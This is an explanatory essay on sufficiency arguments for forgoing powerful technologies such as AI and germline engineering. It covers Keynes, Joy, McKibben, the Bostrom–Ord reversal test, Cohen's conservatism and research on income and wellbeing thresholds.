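# Sufficiency arguments for restraint in developing powerful technologies, including advanced AI

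## What a sufficiency argument claims

A sufficiency argument is an argument for forgoing a technology because people have enough of what matters, or can get enough without it. Writers who make this argument ask why people should run a serious risk to improve life if it is already good enough. They have asked this about economic growth, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI). They recommend restraint, which means deliberately not developing a technology, or not developing it past a stated point, even though people could.

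Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that a superintelligent system could set its own goals, and that it might emerge if an AI with general human-level abilities began to improve itself. They cite a survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, though about two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Sufficiency arguments are meant for situations like this, where the possible gains are large and the chance of disaster is too high to ignore.

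### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. There is a threshold, that is, a level of some good at which a person or a society has enough.
2. People have reached the threshold, or can reach it without the technology.
3. The technology carries a serious risk, or destroys something of value.
4. Gains beyond the threshold do not justify that risk or loss.
5. So people should forgo the technology.

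A critic can deny any one of the four premises and accept the rest. Identifying the disputed premise is useful because different evidence would settle each one.

Premise 1 must specify which good it is about, because income, health, length of life and freedom would each have a different threshold, and some may have none. Critics dispute this premise when they hold that no level of health is "enough" while a cure remains possible, or when they doubt that a society could measure "enough" at all.

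The objection from unmet need applies to premise 2, a factual claim about particular people at a particular time. Even O'Neill and colleagues, who want an economy whose goal is enough for all, write that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. A defender must then rely on the words "or can reach it without the technology" and show another route, such as redistribution or wider use of older technology. Similarly, if a technology could postpone ageing and death, a critic may say that nobody alive has yet had enough life.

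Some critics of premise 3 think engineers can make the technology safe. Others agree that it is dangerous but argue that restraint is dangerous too, because a society without growth or new inventions might be less able to survive a pandemic or keep the peace. They think the comparison has to include the risks of both restraint and development.

Premise 4 is a value judgement, and it makes this a sufficiency argument. People who believe that each gain in wealth, knowledge or life is worth about as much as the last will reject it even if they accept the other premises.

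The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone, because a country that holds back while its rivals carry on gives up the benefits and still faces the danger. Anyone who draws conclusion 5 therefore has to explain who would set the limit and how they would enforce it.

### Expected value and marginal utility

Two concepts from economics help in judging premise 4. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Marginal utility is the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of a good. Economists usually assume that it diminishes as the person gets more of the good, so an extra £1,000 a year does more for a poor household than for a rich one.

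Example (with invented numbers):

Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of doubling everyone's income and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Measured by income alone, going ahead looks like an excellent bet, because its expected value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times present income. Measured by wellbeing, the result can be different. If people are already comfortable, doubling their income might raise their wellbeing only from 100 to 110, where extinction counts as 0. The expected value of going ahead is then 0.9 × 110 = 99, which is less than the 100 they already have, so they should decline.

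The result depends on both numbers. At a 5 per cent risk of extinction the expected value is 104.5, and the same people should accept. The break-even risk is 1 − 100/110, or about 9 per cent. If doubled income raised the value of life only to 101 rather than 110, the break-even risk would fall to about 1 per cent. Diminishing marginal utility thus lowers the risk worth taking, but only to zero if further gains are worth nothing.

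### Danger, precaution and safety pauses

People often confuse the sufficiency argument with three other arguments for restraint. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what would change the speaker's mind.

Someone who makes a pure danger argument holds that the risk is too high whatever the benefit, and does not rely on premises 1 and 2. They would still object if it were proved that billions of people needed the technology, but not if it were proved safe.

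Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific proof is no reason to delay protective measures where serious harm is possible. The principle affects how much evidence premise 3 requires. Someone can fully accept the principle and still believe that humanity badly needs the technology.

A safety pause is meant to last until developers can build the technology safely, and its supporters generally expect to want the technology eventually. A sufficiency argument has no such endpoint. Evidence that people lack something important that only the technology can supply would defeat it. Better safety engineering also weakens the argument if premise 3 is about the risk of accident or misuse, but may make no difference if premise 3 is about the loss of something valuable.

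In practice the same authors move between these positions. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of the world economy by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists questions for society to answer before it adopts any new technology widely. The first two are about the technology's physical and social side-effects, and about which social changes must come first and how long they would take. A safety pause could allow time to answer both. The third would remain even if the technology worked perfectly: if it removes some natural limit to growth, which limit would come next, and would people prefer its pressures to the present ones?

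### Why further gains might count for less

Premise 4 can rest on three different grounds, and the strength of the conclusion depends on which one a defender chooses.

The most familiar ground for a sufficiency argument is falling marginal utility. Post-growth economics replaces growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal in rich countries with wellbeing within ecological limits. O'Neill and colleagues report that one of its standard claims is that once people's needs are met, additional income does not significantly improve their wellbeing. Researchers can test this kind of claim against data. The restraint it supports is also the most conditional, because, as the example above shows, a small enough risk or a large enough gain would favor going ahead.

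A second ground is a principle of justice. According to sufficientarianism, justice is mainly about everyone having enough, and people who already have enough do not have a strong claim to more. The gains from a technology might then be large for those who receive them and still fail to justify a risk to everybody else. What matters here is who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. A defender should notice that the principle can also favour development: if a technology would lift people over the threshold and nothing else would, their claim is the urgent one. (Satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, is a rule for making decisions and does not depend on any view of justice.)

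The last of the three grounds is that the technology would cause the loss of something worth keeping. Bill McKibben's book *Enough* (2003) makes this argument against the genetic engineering of human beings. The damage occurs when the technology does exactly what its designers intended, so making it safer does not answer the objection. This ground therefore supports the firmest restraint of the three. It is also the hardest to establish, because the defender has to persuade people with quite different ideas of a good life that the thing is valuable and that the technology would destroy it.

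### From Keynes to Joy

The modern discussion of "enough" owes much to the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly solved by then if there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

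Keynes's reasoning depends on dividing human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours' situation, and relative needs only because satisfying those needs makes them feel superior. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. Absolute needs have a threshold, which he said people reach when they prefer to devote their further energies to non-economic purposes. Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would then be enough.

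This supplies premise 1 and a forecast of premise 2, but not the conclusion that we should exercise restraint. Keynes wrote that "the time for all this is not yet" and that people would have to keep treating avarice as useful for at least another hundred years. Among the conditions for reaching that future, he listed a willingness to entrust scientific matters to science. He added that pursuing economic aims for others would remain reasonable after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself, which leaves much room for further development while anyone is still poor.

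Keynes's hundred years end in 2030, and the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. One explanation, in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, is that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Another, suggested by Keynes's remark about relative needs, is that people may keep working for advantages over their neighbours long after meeting their absolute needs. The two explanations have different consequences for premise 2. If the problem is unequal distribution, a society can be rich enough on average while many of its members are not. If the problem is rivalry, people may never reach a threshold defined by what they choose to do, and a defender of sufficiency will need a definition that does not rely on their choices.

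In the 1970s the question became whether growth should stop. Meadows and colleagues used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and warned mainly that continued growth was not feasible because it would overshoot the planet's limits and end in collapse. They also described a deliberate alternative, a sustainable world economy that could meet everyone's basic material needs. In one model run, population stopped growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1990, while society cut pollution and resource use per unit of output to a quarter of their 1970 values and shifted spending towards services and food. Average income settled at about $1,800 a head, which was half the American average at the time, equal to the European average and three times the world average. Technical progress would continue, for instance in recycling, solar energy and medicine, and people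 could take the benefit of higher productivity as leisure.

Economists attacked the warning more than the alternative. Solow's *Is the end of the world at hand?* (1973) distinguished whether growth is desirable from whether it is possible, and mainly addressed the second question. In passages that The Old Canard's *Denial, Then and Now* (2015) quotes to criticise, Solow argues that output per unit of natural resources could rise more or less exponentially, as output per worker had, so collapse was not inevitable. Gordon (1976) thought the argument about physical limits was sterile and wanted to discuss the direction of growth instead. In his view, most of the problems of the coming decades would need more growth of the right kind, and the MIT team was seriously mistaken to treat rich and poor countries as a single unit.

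If Solow's point about resources is correct, it defeats an argument from physical limits but not a sufficiency argument, because growth that is possible may still not be worth its downsides. Gordon's point about poor countries is a stronger objection to the sufficiency argument because it bears directly on premise 2.

The 1992 sequel to the 1972 study showed how difficult it is to put a figure on premise 1. In it, three of the original authors described a world with "a definition of 'enough'", which they set at an industrial output of $350 per person per year, and they said this was about South Korea's level. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, replied that South Korea's GDP per person was $7,190 and that $350 would mean the living standards of Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows, one of the three, explained that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted it on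 that basis to a national product of around $1,900 per person in 1990, still less than a tenth of the average for the industrialised countries. The error does not rule out a threshold, but it shows that a threshold in money is meaningless until its proponents say what it counts and in which year's prices.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifted the question from growth to particular technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including the intelligent machines he thought possible by 2030. The products of these technologies might copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit, and individuals or small groups might cause such an accident with knowledge alone. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous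 by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

For most of the essay, Joy argues from danger, citing the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 per cent. Few people would need to be persuaded that they already have enough before giving up a technology that carried such a risk. Joy turns to sufficiency near the end, where he questions whether people need to run this risk to gain "yet more knowledge and yet more things", and answers that "common sense says that there is a limit to our material needs". He applies the same reasoning to near immortality, which he calls only one of several possible utopias. The passage is short and gives no measure of the limit, but the case for relinquishment would depend on it if the danger turned out to be much smaller than Joy feared.

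Joy's model was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, followed by the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This is good evidence that states can practise restraint, but weaker evidence for premise 4. By his account, the weapons the United States gave up would have made it less secure once others copied them, whereas he expected genetic engineering to provide treatments or even cures for most diseases. Restraint in genetic engineering would therefore mean giving up far more.

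One early reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. Joy had anticipated part of the difficulty, acknowledging that companies were developing these technologies for commercial use. He accepted that verifying relinquishment would require a regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", and that this would compromise some privacy and trade secrets.

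## The argument that human life is already good enough to keep

McKibben's *Enough*, published three years after Joy's essay, covers the same three technologies, including nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). McKibben shared some of Joy's fears about accidents, but his main objection would hold even if nothing went wrong. On his page for the book, he warns that each technology threatens to take people "past a point of no return", beyond which they risk losing all meaning.

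### McKibben's case against engineering people

Most of his argument concerns human germline engineering, which means changing the genes of an embryo so that the person who grows from it, and that person's descendants, carry the change in every cell. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people in the West already have enough years, comfort, possessions and ability.
2. Much of the meaning in a life comes from the effort and choice that a person puts into it.
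3. People whose parents had selected their talents and moods could not tell which achievements and feelings were their own.
4. Parents who wanted to stop could not do so alone, because other parents would carry on.
5. People should therefore agree, as a society, to stop.

McKibben treats having enough as something people decide. In a passage that Steven Martinovich quotes in The Christian Science Monitor's *Please, sir, could I have less?*, he writes that people need to "decide" that most of them in the West live "long enough", and to "declare" that they have "ease enough" and "enough stuff". He then adds intelligence and capability to the list. No measurement could refute a threshold set by decision, but nobody has to accept it either. His claim is also limited to the West, which leaves out most of the people whom the objection from unmet need is about.

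McKibben calls the place to stop the "enough point", which a review in Publishers Weekly describes as a subtle moral and spiritual boundary. In practice, according to Margaret Atwood in The New York Review of Books, he accepts plastic surgery, hormones, vitamin pills and somatic gene therapy, which treats a patient's own body, but rejects inserting new genes into embryos. Chessa (2004), reviewing *Enough* for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, adds that McKibben supports screening embryos for genetic disease, though he admits that the line between a disease and a merely less than ideal trait is murky.

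McKibben needs both a level of wellbeing that counts as enough and a line between acceptable and unacceptable technologies. The level does not determine the line, since he would rule out engineering a child even for a family with far less than enough and allow vitamins even for a very rich one. He therefore has to base the line on his claims about meaning.

McKibben (2003), in *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, uses a marathon he ran in Ottawa at 41 as his model of a meaningful achievement. He had trained for months to finish in three hours and 20 minutes, which he knew was at the outer edge of what he could do. By about mile 23 he could tell that the training had worked but would not get him to the finish by itself, and from there the race became more a mental test than a physical one. Salon's review (2003) uses the example to raise the question of whether an engineered runner would feel that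 the achievement was hers or her geneticist's.

McKibben extends the worry from achievements to feelings. In an excerpt from the book, he imagines a sixteen-year-old girl who feels happy and doesn't know why. She may be falling in love for the first time, or an artificial chromosome that her parents bought may be making her body produce more serotonin, and she cannot find out which. If they also paid for more intelligence, she cannot be sure that her doubts are her own. In another passage, which Chessa quotes, a daughter cannot take much pride in her good grades because she will know that she was "specced" for them, however hard she worked.

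Parents already shape their children in many ways, so McKibben needs to explain why genes are different. An essay in The Christian Century argues that a person can stop taking an antidepressant such as Prozac, but would find it hard to rebel against proteins that their own cells produce for life. McKibben also argues from history that the loss would be final. In Chessa's summary, earlier technical advances stripped away the settings where people used to find meaning, such as the church, the village, the family and nature, leaving only individuality and autonomy, which germline engineering would now take away too.

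### Why he thinks individuals cannot opt out

McKibben rejects the reply that people who dislike the technology can decline to use it. He calls these "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", a line that Ronald Bailey quotes to attack in Reason's *Enough Already*. Neither the engineered child nor that child's descendants choose the technology. McKibben says parents would lose their liberty even earlier.

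They would lose it through competition. In a 2019 interview with Democracy Now!, a US news programme, McKibben describes a parent who pays to upgrade a first child and returns to the clinic five years later, when the same money buys twice as much and the elder child is obsolete, like an old phone. Chessa reports a version of the argument about work, that if people are always more capable than those born three or four years before them, employers have little reason to keep the older ones. A couple who would rather not engineer their child must then weigh their scruples against the child's prospects.

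How bad this pressure would be depends on whether the trait meets what Keynes called an absolute need or a relative one. If parents all buy height or charm so that their children can outdo others, they all pay and no child gains an advantage. If they buy resistance to disease, every child benefits, even though the parents felt pressured to buy it. McKibben's argument is therefore strong for traits that matter mainly by comparison and much weaker for other traits.

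He concludes that the decision has to be political. He points to societies that renounced a technology, including the Amish, and expects democracies to choose their limits the same way they settle other competing ideas.

### What the reviewers disputed

Bailey's central point is about liberty. If genes "program" people, he argues, they already do so, only with a program nobody chose. No one alive today consented to being born or to their genes. If freedom depended on not knowing what one's genes do, genetic testing alone would destroy it. Bailey also thinks McKibben exaggerates what genes can do. Identical twins share all their genes and a womb, yet by his account their intelligence, personality and weight correlate only 60 to 70 per cent.

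He also compares genetic engineering with older technologies. Electricity and indoor plumbing removed some of life's burdens without leaving people short of challenges, and rock climbers still test themselves although they use ropes. An enhanced climber would need a harder rock face. This answers the marathon example well, because McKibben was running at the limit of his ability, and an engineered runner would have a limit too. It answers the example of the sixteen-year-old less completely, because the problem there is where her happiness comes from, and that problem would remain however hard her life was.

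Chessa makes a narrower version of the same point. A gifted pianist who was not genetically engineered could also worry that her genes deserve the credit, but people do not seem to suffer much from such thoughts. McKibben therefore has to show that being designed is worse than merely having genes. Chessa thinks he missed a chance to do so, and suggests he could have argued that parents who choose a genome become responsible for it, and that their guilt or expectations could weigh on the child.

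No engineered people existed in 2003, so there was no evidence on this. The Texas Observer quotes a reviewer, Angier, who was "deeply skeptical" that designer babies were anywhere near. By 2019 McKibben could point to twins in China whose genes a doctor had altered before birth. The doctor was trying to protect them from HIV, so their lives will provide little evidence about people engineered for cheerfulness or good grades.

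Bailey rejects the political solution altogether because he thinks choices about birth, disease and death are personal. He takes the Amish as proof, since they decline technologies while the society around them keeps using them. The rulers of imperial China and feudal Japan, McKibben's other examples, renounced technologies to protect their own power. Bailey says less about competition between parents. He expects enhancements to become cheap and common, which would narrow the gap between rich and poor children. It would also widen the gap between most children and those whose parents refuse enhancements.

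Other reviewers were friendlier but still doubted that a limit would hold. Martinovich says the call for "enough" is probably unrealistic given people's thirst for knowledge, and notes McKibben's admission that only authoritarian governments have had even modest success in denying progress. Chessa wonders how long a society can suppress a new technology. Atwood agrees with McKibben about what people should do, but is "not too sure" that they will. These doubts are about whether McKibben's conclusion can or will be carried out, so a reader could share all of them and still believe that he is right about meaning.

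### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a more general challenge to anyone who thinks people have enough of some trait. They consider a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, and suspect that many who oppose it do so out of status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

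They cite psychological evidence that the bias is common. In one study, researchers surveyed two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with the reliable supply preferred what they had, and under 6 per cent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with the unreliable supply, 58 per cent preferred what they had, and under 6 per cent wanted the other group's service.

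The reversal test applies when someone believes that increasing a trait would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask them whether *reducing* it would be good. If they say no, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible levels of a trait can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them. Anyone who claims that it is therefore has to explain why. If they cannot, they may well be showing status quo bias.

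Example:

Anyone who thinks it would be bad for people to live much longer than they do now can be asked whether shorter lives would be better. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking this question in its report *Beyond Therapy*. It expressed many reservations about extending life, but said that it would not favour shortening lives and that it did not regard the present average as ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject. Life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years over the previous century, so a council with the same reservations in 1900 could have defended a much shorter life as long enough.

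Bostrom and Ord accept that people can meet the challenge, and they discuss four ways of doing so:

- Evolution may have set the trait at its best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Changing the trait may cost more than the change is worth. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit.
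- The possible losses may be larger than the possible gains, once their probabilities are taken into account.
- The change may create different people instead of benefiting those who exist, and some moral theories give no credit for that.

They argue that none of these justifies keeping human intelligence where it is. To answer opponents who cite the costs or risks of change, they add a second thought experiment, the double reversal test. Suppose that a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they were before the disaster. Should they put more poison in the water to stay as they are?

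Almost anyone would say no. But leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned. Anyone who accepts that result in the story needs a reason to refuse it in real life, and the difficulty of adjusting to greater intelligence can't be that reason, because the people in the story would face it too.

Both tests work against the bare claim that people have "enough intelligence". If McKibben would object to making everyone slightly less intelligent, he has to say what is special about the present level. The tests work less well against his argument about meaning, which concerns who selects a trait and depends little on how much of it people have. The poisoned-water story involves somatic therapy, which McKibben accepts. A closer test would involve a poison that harmed embryos, so that parents could protect their children only by altering the children's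 genes. Most parents would presumably do it, and their daughters could then wonder at sixteen whether the happiness they felt was their own.

Bostrom and Ord make a related concession about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden". Sandel seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have today, so he is not defending the status quo and may pass the test. McKibben's position is harder to defend because he supports embryo screening, which gives parents more control than earlier generations had. He would have to explain why control should increase that far and no further. He believes that meaning has been declining almost since civilisation began, so he could answer that the present is well below the best level and that one more step would destroy what is left. That would meet the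 burden of proof if his account of engineered lives were right.

The tests also do not refute everyone who argues from sufficiency. People who reject a 10 per cent risk of extinction in return for a modest rise in wellbeing can agree that the rise would be good but deny that it is worth the risk, which is the third answer Bostrom and Ord allow. The dispute is then about probabilities, and Bostrom and Ord reply that greater intelligence might reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, so a fair comparison has to count the risks of staying the same. They add in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

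### Cohen's defence of existing value

One reply to the charge of bias is to admit the preference for what exists and argue that it is reasonable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, was not defending conservative politics.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with a case in which Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use its unique material to carve an Eve that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. Cohen thinks he should not. On his view, someone who would always make the exchange treats the statue as a mere container for beauty and misses its particular value, which is the value it has as the particular thing it is. Cohen also recognises personal value, which a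 thing has because of its relation to someone, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one. He defends more briefly the view that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape them.

Cohen had human enhancement in mind. He describes a man who gradually replaces defective parts of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls this "surely a ghastly scenario". He also would not want genetic engineers to remove all of people's bad features, partly because faults such as envy are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

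This gives McKibben a reason he lacked for keeping human beings as they are, one that does not require the present level of any trait to be the best. But Cohen's bias can be outweighed. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the rule as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of an existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight *x* has because it exists. People should replace *x* only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*). With invented numbers, if the existing thing is worth 100 and its extra weight is 15, they should refuse a replacement worth 110 and accept one worth 120. Cohen did not say how large the extra weight should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with others.

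Bader also finds a puzzle in the rule. Suppose people accept the replacement worth 110. Because it now exists, it gains extra weight. If that weight is also 15, they have lost 115 and gained 125. The rule therefore implies that they should dread the exchange beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Applied to human enhancement, the principle could support restraint today and, once engineered people existed, keeping those people as they were. It favours whatever valuable thing already exists and does not identify a point at which humanity has enough.

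Other philosophers have tried to give the idea a stronger justification. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on psychology, since people become attached to things that are part of their lives and breaking an attachment is painful. Bostrom and Ord allow for something similar when they say that a person who grows fond of a mug and refuses to trade it need not be irrational. Attachment is a reason for caution about rapid change, but probably a temporary one, because children who grow up with a technology aren't attached to life without it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. That explanation would fit *David* well, and it might fit a species with a long history.

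Cohen's principle is about destroying one valuable thing to make room for another, so it matters what a technology replaces. A drug that sharpens an adult's memory leaves the same person, and a machine that makes cheap goods may not destroy anything people cherish. Germline engineering doesn't remove an existing person either, so anyone who uses the principle to oppose it has to say that the valuable thing at stake is humanity as we know it. Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view offers no sweeping objection to enhancement, though it may limit how people should go about it. It can even support enhancements that preserve what is valuable in human beings. They also note that it gives a reason to prolong the lives of existing people instead of replacing them with a new generation, which is in tension with McKibben's claim that people live long enough.

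McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, connects this way of thinking with sufficientarianism. He argues that people who appreciate the world as given to them should want everyone to have enough, and should not try to remove every inequality that results from luck. He adds that gratitude for human life is a reason to oppose whatever threatens it. A society could therefore accept Cohen's principle and still develop a great deal of medicine. The principle is most useful for identifying what a technology would destroy, so that people count that as a loss even when they decide to go ahead.

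### An exchange about 2010 and AI

In January 2024, a contributor signing as H.F. raised the same dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. H.F. described a future in which people live much as they did in 2010 for 10,000 years or more. Nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, or else governments ban or limit it. Narrower AI advances little. Nobody uploads a mind to a computer, and everyone dies within about a hundred years of birth. H.F. asked why people could not simply accept this future, and told readers to leave aside whether anyone could stop AI in practice.

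Much of H.F.'s case is about danger. H.F. argues that the surest protection against a hostile AI is never to build it, and thinks that people who try to escape death through technology would probably cause more deaths than they prevent. But some of the case would hold even if AI were safe. H.F. regards being biological, mortal and earthbound as essential to being human, so turning people into digital minds would destroy humanity even if the minds were happy. H.F. also asks what would be "suboptimal" about a sustainable life on Earth for us and our descendants, which is close to the views of both McKibben and Cohen.

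Few of the replies claimed that the 2010 world would be terrible for people. One commenter said that it would not be terrible, apart from the suffering of farmed and wild animals, but that a world with the new technologies would be much better. Others pointed to the enormous number of digital minds that the universe could support. H.F. answered that these would not be persons and that the number of lives does not determine value. Another reply said "I think dying is bad" and added that people could pursue longer lives without AGI, only more slowly. These commenters reject premise 4, that further gains do not justify the risk. Better forecasts would not settle the disagreement, because H.F. does not count digital lives as gains at all.

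Another commenter thought that climate change, nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources would eventually cause the 2010 world to collapse. H.F. replied that people have recovered from collapses before, and that even a *certain* collapse without AGI would be better than AGI with more than a 5 per cent chance of extinction, a probability taken from a survey of AI researchers. If extinction counts as 0 and a future with successful AGI as 100, a 5 per cent risk of extinction leaves an expected value of 95. H.F. must therefore either value life after a collapse at about 95 or more, or consider extinction far worse than the loss of everything good that would have followed. H.F. does call extinction "uniquely tragic".

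Nobody in the exchange mentioned the reversal test, but it clearly applies, because anyone who would stop at 2010 has to explain why 1910 would not have been just as good a place to stop. One commenter came close to this question by saying that the human condition in 2010 was the same as it is now and as it was 20,000 years ago, because people have always wanted more. H.F. answered that since 2010 people had become generally aware that they might really go beyond human limits. This answer makes 2010 a boundary between kinds of change, like McKibben's enough point, so H.F. does not have to claim that life was at its best then. But H.F. weakened it elsewhere by proposing that society aim for 70 to 80 years of healthy life and describing that as the model people had followed throughout history before 2020. For most of history people did not expect to live that long in good health, and they expect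 it now because earlier generations did not settle for the lives they had.

In a note added to the post on 15 January 2024, H.F. wrote that after these and other discussions it no longer seemed realistic to halt technological progress permanently, and doubted that even a long pause in AI development was feasible. In the note, H.F. did not withdraw the claim that the 2010 world would have been good enough.

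## How enough could be measured

McKibben wanted people to decide that they have enough, and H.F. picked a year. Someone who disagrees with either of them has nothing to check. Premise 1, the claim that a threshold exists, needs a measure, and writers on sufficiency have mainly used four:

- Income, which governments record routinely but which counts only what people can buy.
- Reported wellbeing, meaning people's own answers to questions about how they feel or how satisfied they are with their lives.
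- Basic needs or capabilities. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, such as eat properly or take part in public life.
- The Doughnut, the economist Kate Raworth's name for a range between a social minimum and an ecological ceiling.

A sum of money can only be enough for some purpose, so researchers have looked for the income at which another measure, usually reported wellbeing, stops improving. If such a point existed, it would give premise 1 a number and make premise 4 much easier to defend.

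### Income and satisfaction with life

The economist Richard Easterlin started this line of research with *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), which brought together 30 surveys from 1946 to 1970, covering 19 countries. Some asked people whether they were very happy, fairly happy or not very happy. Others used a ladder devised by Hadley Cantril, on which 0 is the worst life respondents can imagine for themselves and 10 is the best.

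In every survey Easterlin examined, people in the highest status group were happier on average than people in the lowest. Across countries, the link between income and happiness was much weaker, and in the United States higher incomes since 1946 had not systematically brought greater happiness. Easterlin concluded that rising output also raises people's aspirations, which cancels the expected gain in happiness.

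Other economists later revised this into the claim that income helps people whose basic needs are unmet but stops helping above a threshold, usually between $8,000 and $25,000 per person. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) tested a strong version of the claim, in which income above the threshold has no relation to wellbeing, and a weak version, in which the relation is only flatter among the rich than among the poor.

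Their main data came from the Gallup World Poll of 2008 to 2012, which covered 155 countries with over 95 per cent of the world's population. They plotted each country's average position on the ladder against the logarithm of its GDP per person, and let the slope of the line change at $15,000. The line was steeper among the rich countries, with a slope of 0.67 above that point and 0.25 below it. Cut-offs of $8,000 and $25,000 showed no plateau either.

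Stevenson and Wolfers found much the same within countries. Of the 98 countries with enough respondents on both sides of a $15,000 household income to compare the slopes, 61 had a steeper slope above that income and 37 had a flatter one. In an American poll of 1,014 people, 64 per cent of those with household incomes of $50,000 to $75,000 were very satisfied with their lives, compared with 90 per cent of those with $150,000 to $250,000. All eight respondents above $500,000 were very satisfied, but that sample is too small to show much. Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that "if there is a satiation point, we are yet to reach it."

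### Why a logarithmic curve has no threshold

The pattern they describe is a logarithmic curve. If *W* is wellbeing, *y* is income, and *a* and *b* are constants, then

*W* = *a* + *b* ln(*y*)

An extra dollar adds about *b*/*y*, which shrinks as income rises but never reaches zero. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) estimate from more recent Gallup data that *b* is about 0.4 for individuals on the 0–10 ladder. At that value, an extra $1,000 a year would raise the score of someone on $20,000 by about 0.02 points, and that of someone on $200,000 by about 0.002.

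Doubling income, by contrast, adds *b* ln(2), or roughly 0.3 points, whatever the starting income. *Does becoming richer make people happier?*, an IZA World of Labor summary of the same research, gives a similar figure for rich and poor countries. A technology that doubled all incomes would therefore do as much for the rich as for the poor, whereas one that gave every household another $1,000 would do little for the rich.

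People can still set a threshold on such a curve. Someone who thinks an extra $1,000 matters only if it adds at least 0.01 points will set it at about $40,000, while someone whose minimum is 0.005 points will set it at about $80,000. The curve supports the claim that gains diminish (economists would give it a gamma of 1, where gamma measures how fast marginal utility falls), but choosing a threshold also requires a judgement, which the data can't provide, about which gains are too small to count.

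Even the finding of diminishing returns depends on how happiness is scored. Stevenson and Wolfers treat the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" as equal to the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", and they acknowledge that this is ad hoc. If the upper step were a larger improvement in how people feel, the true curve would bend less than the measured one.

### Income and daily mood

Life satisfaction is a considered judgement, separate from day-to-day mood, and researchers once found that mood stops improving above a certain income. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of 1,000 US residents in 2008 and 2009. The survey asked people to answer yes or no to whether they had experienced certain feelings during a lot of the previous day. Life evaluation rose steadily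 with the logarithm of income, but emotional wellbeing did not improve further above about $75,000 a year.

An annual income of $75,000 is probably the best-known figure for "enough" in the literature. Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021) challenged it with a different method. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their smartphones at random moments and asked "How do you feel right now?", with answers on a continuous scale. Across 1,725,994 reports, well-being rose with income at a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

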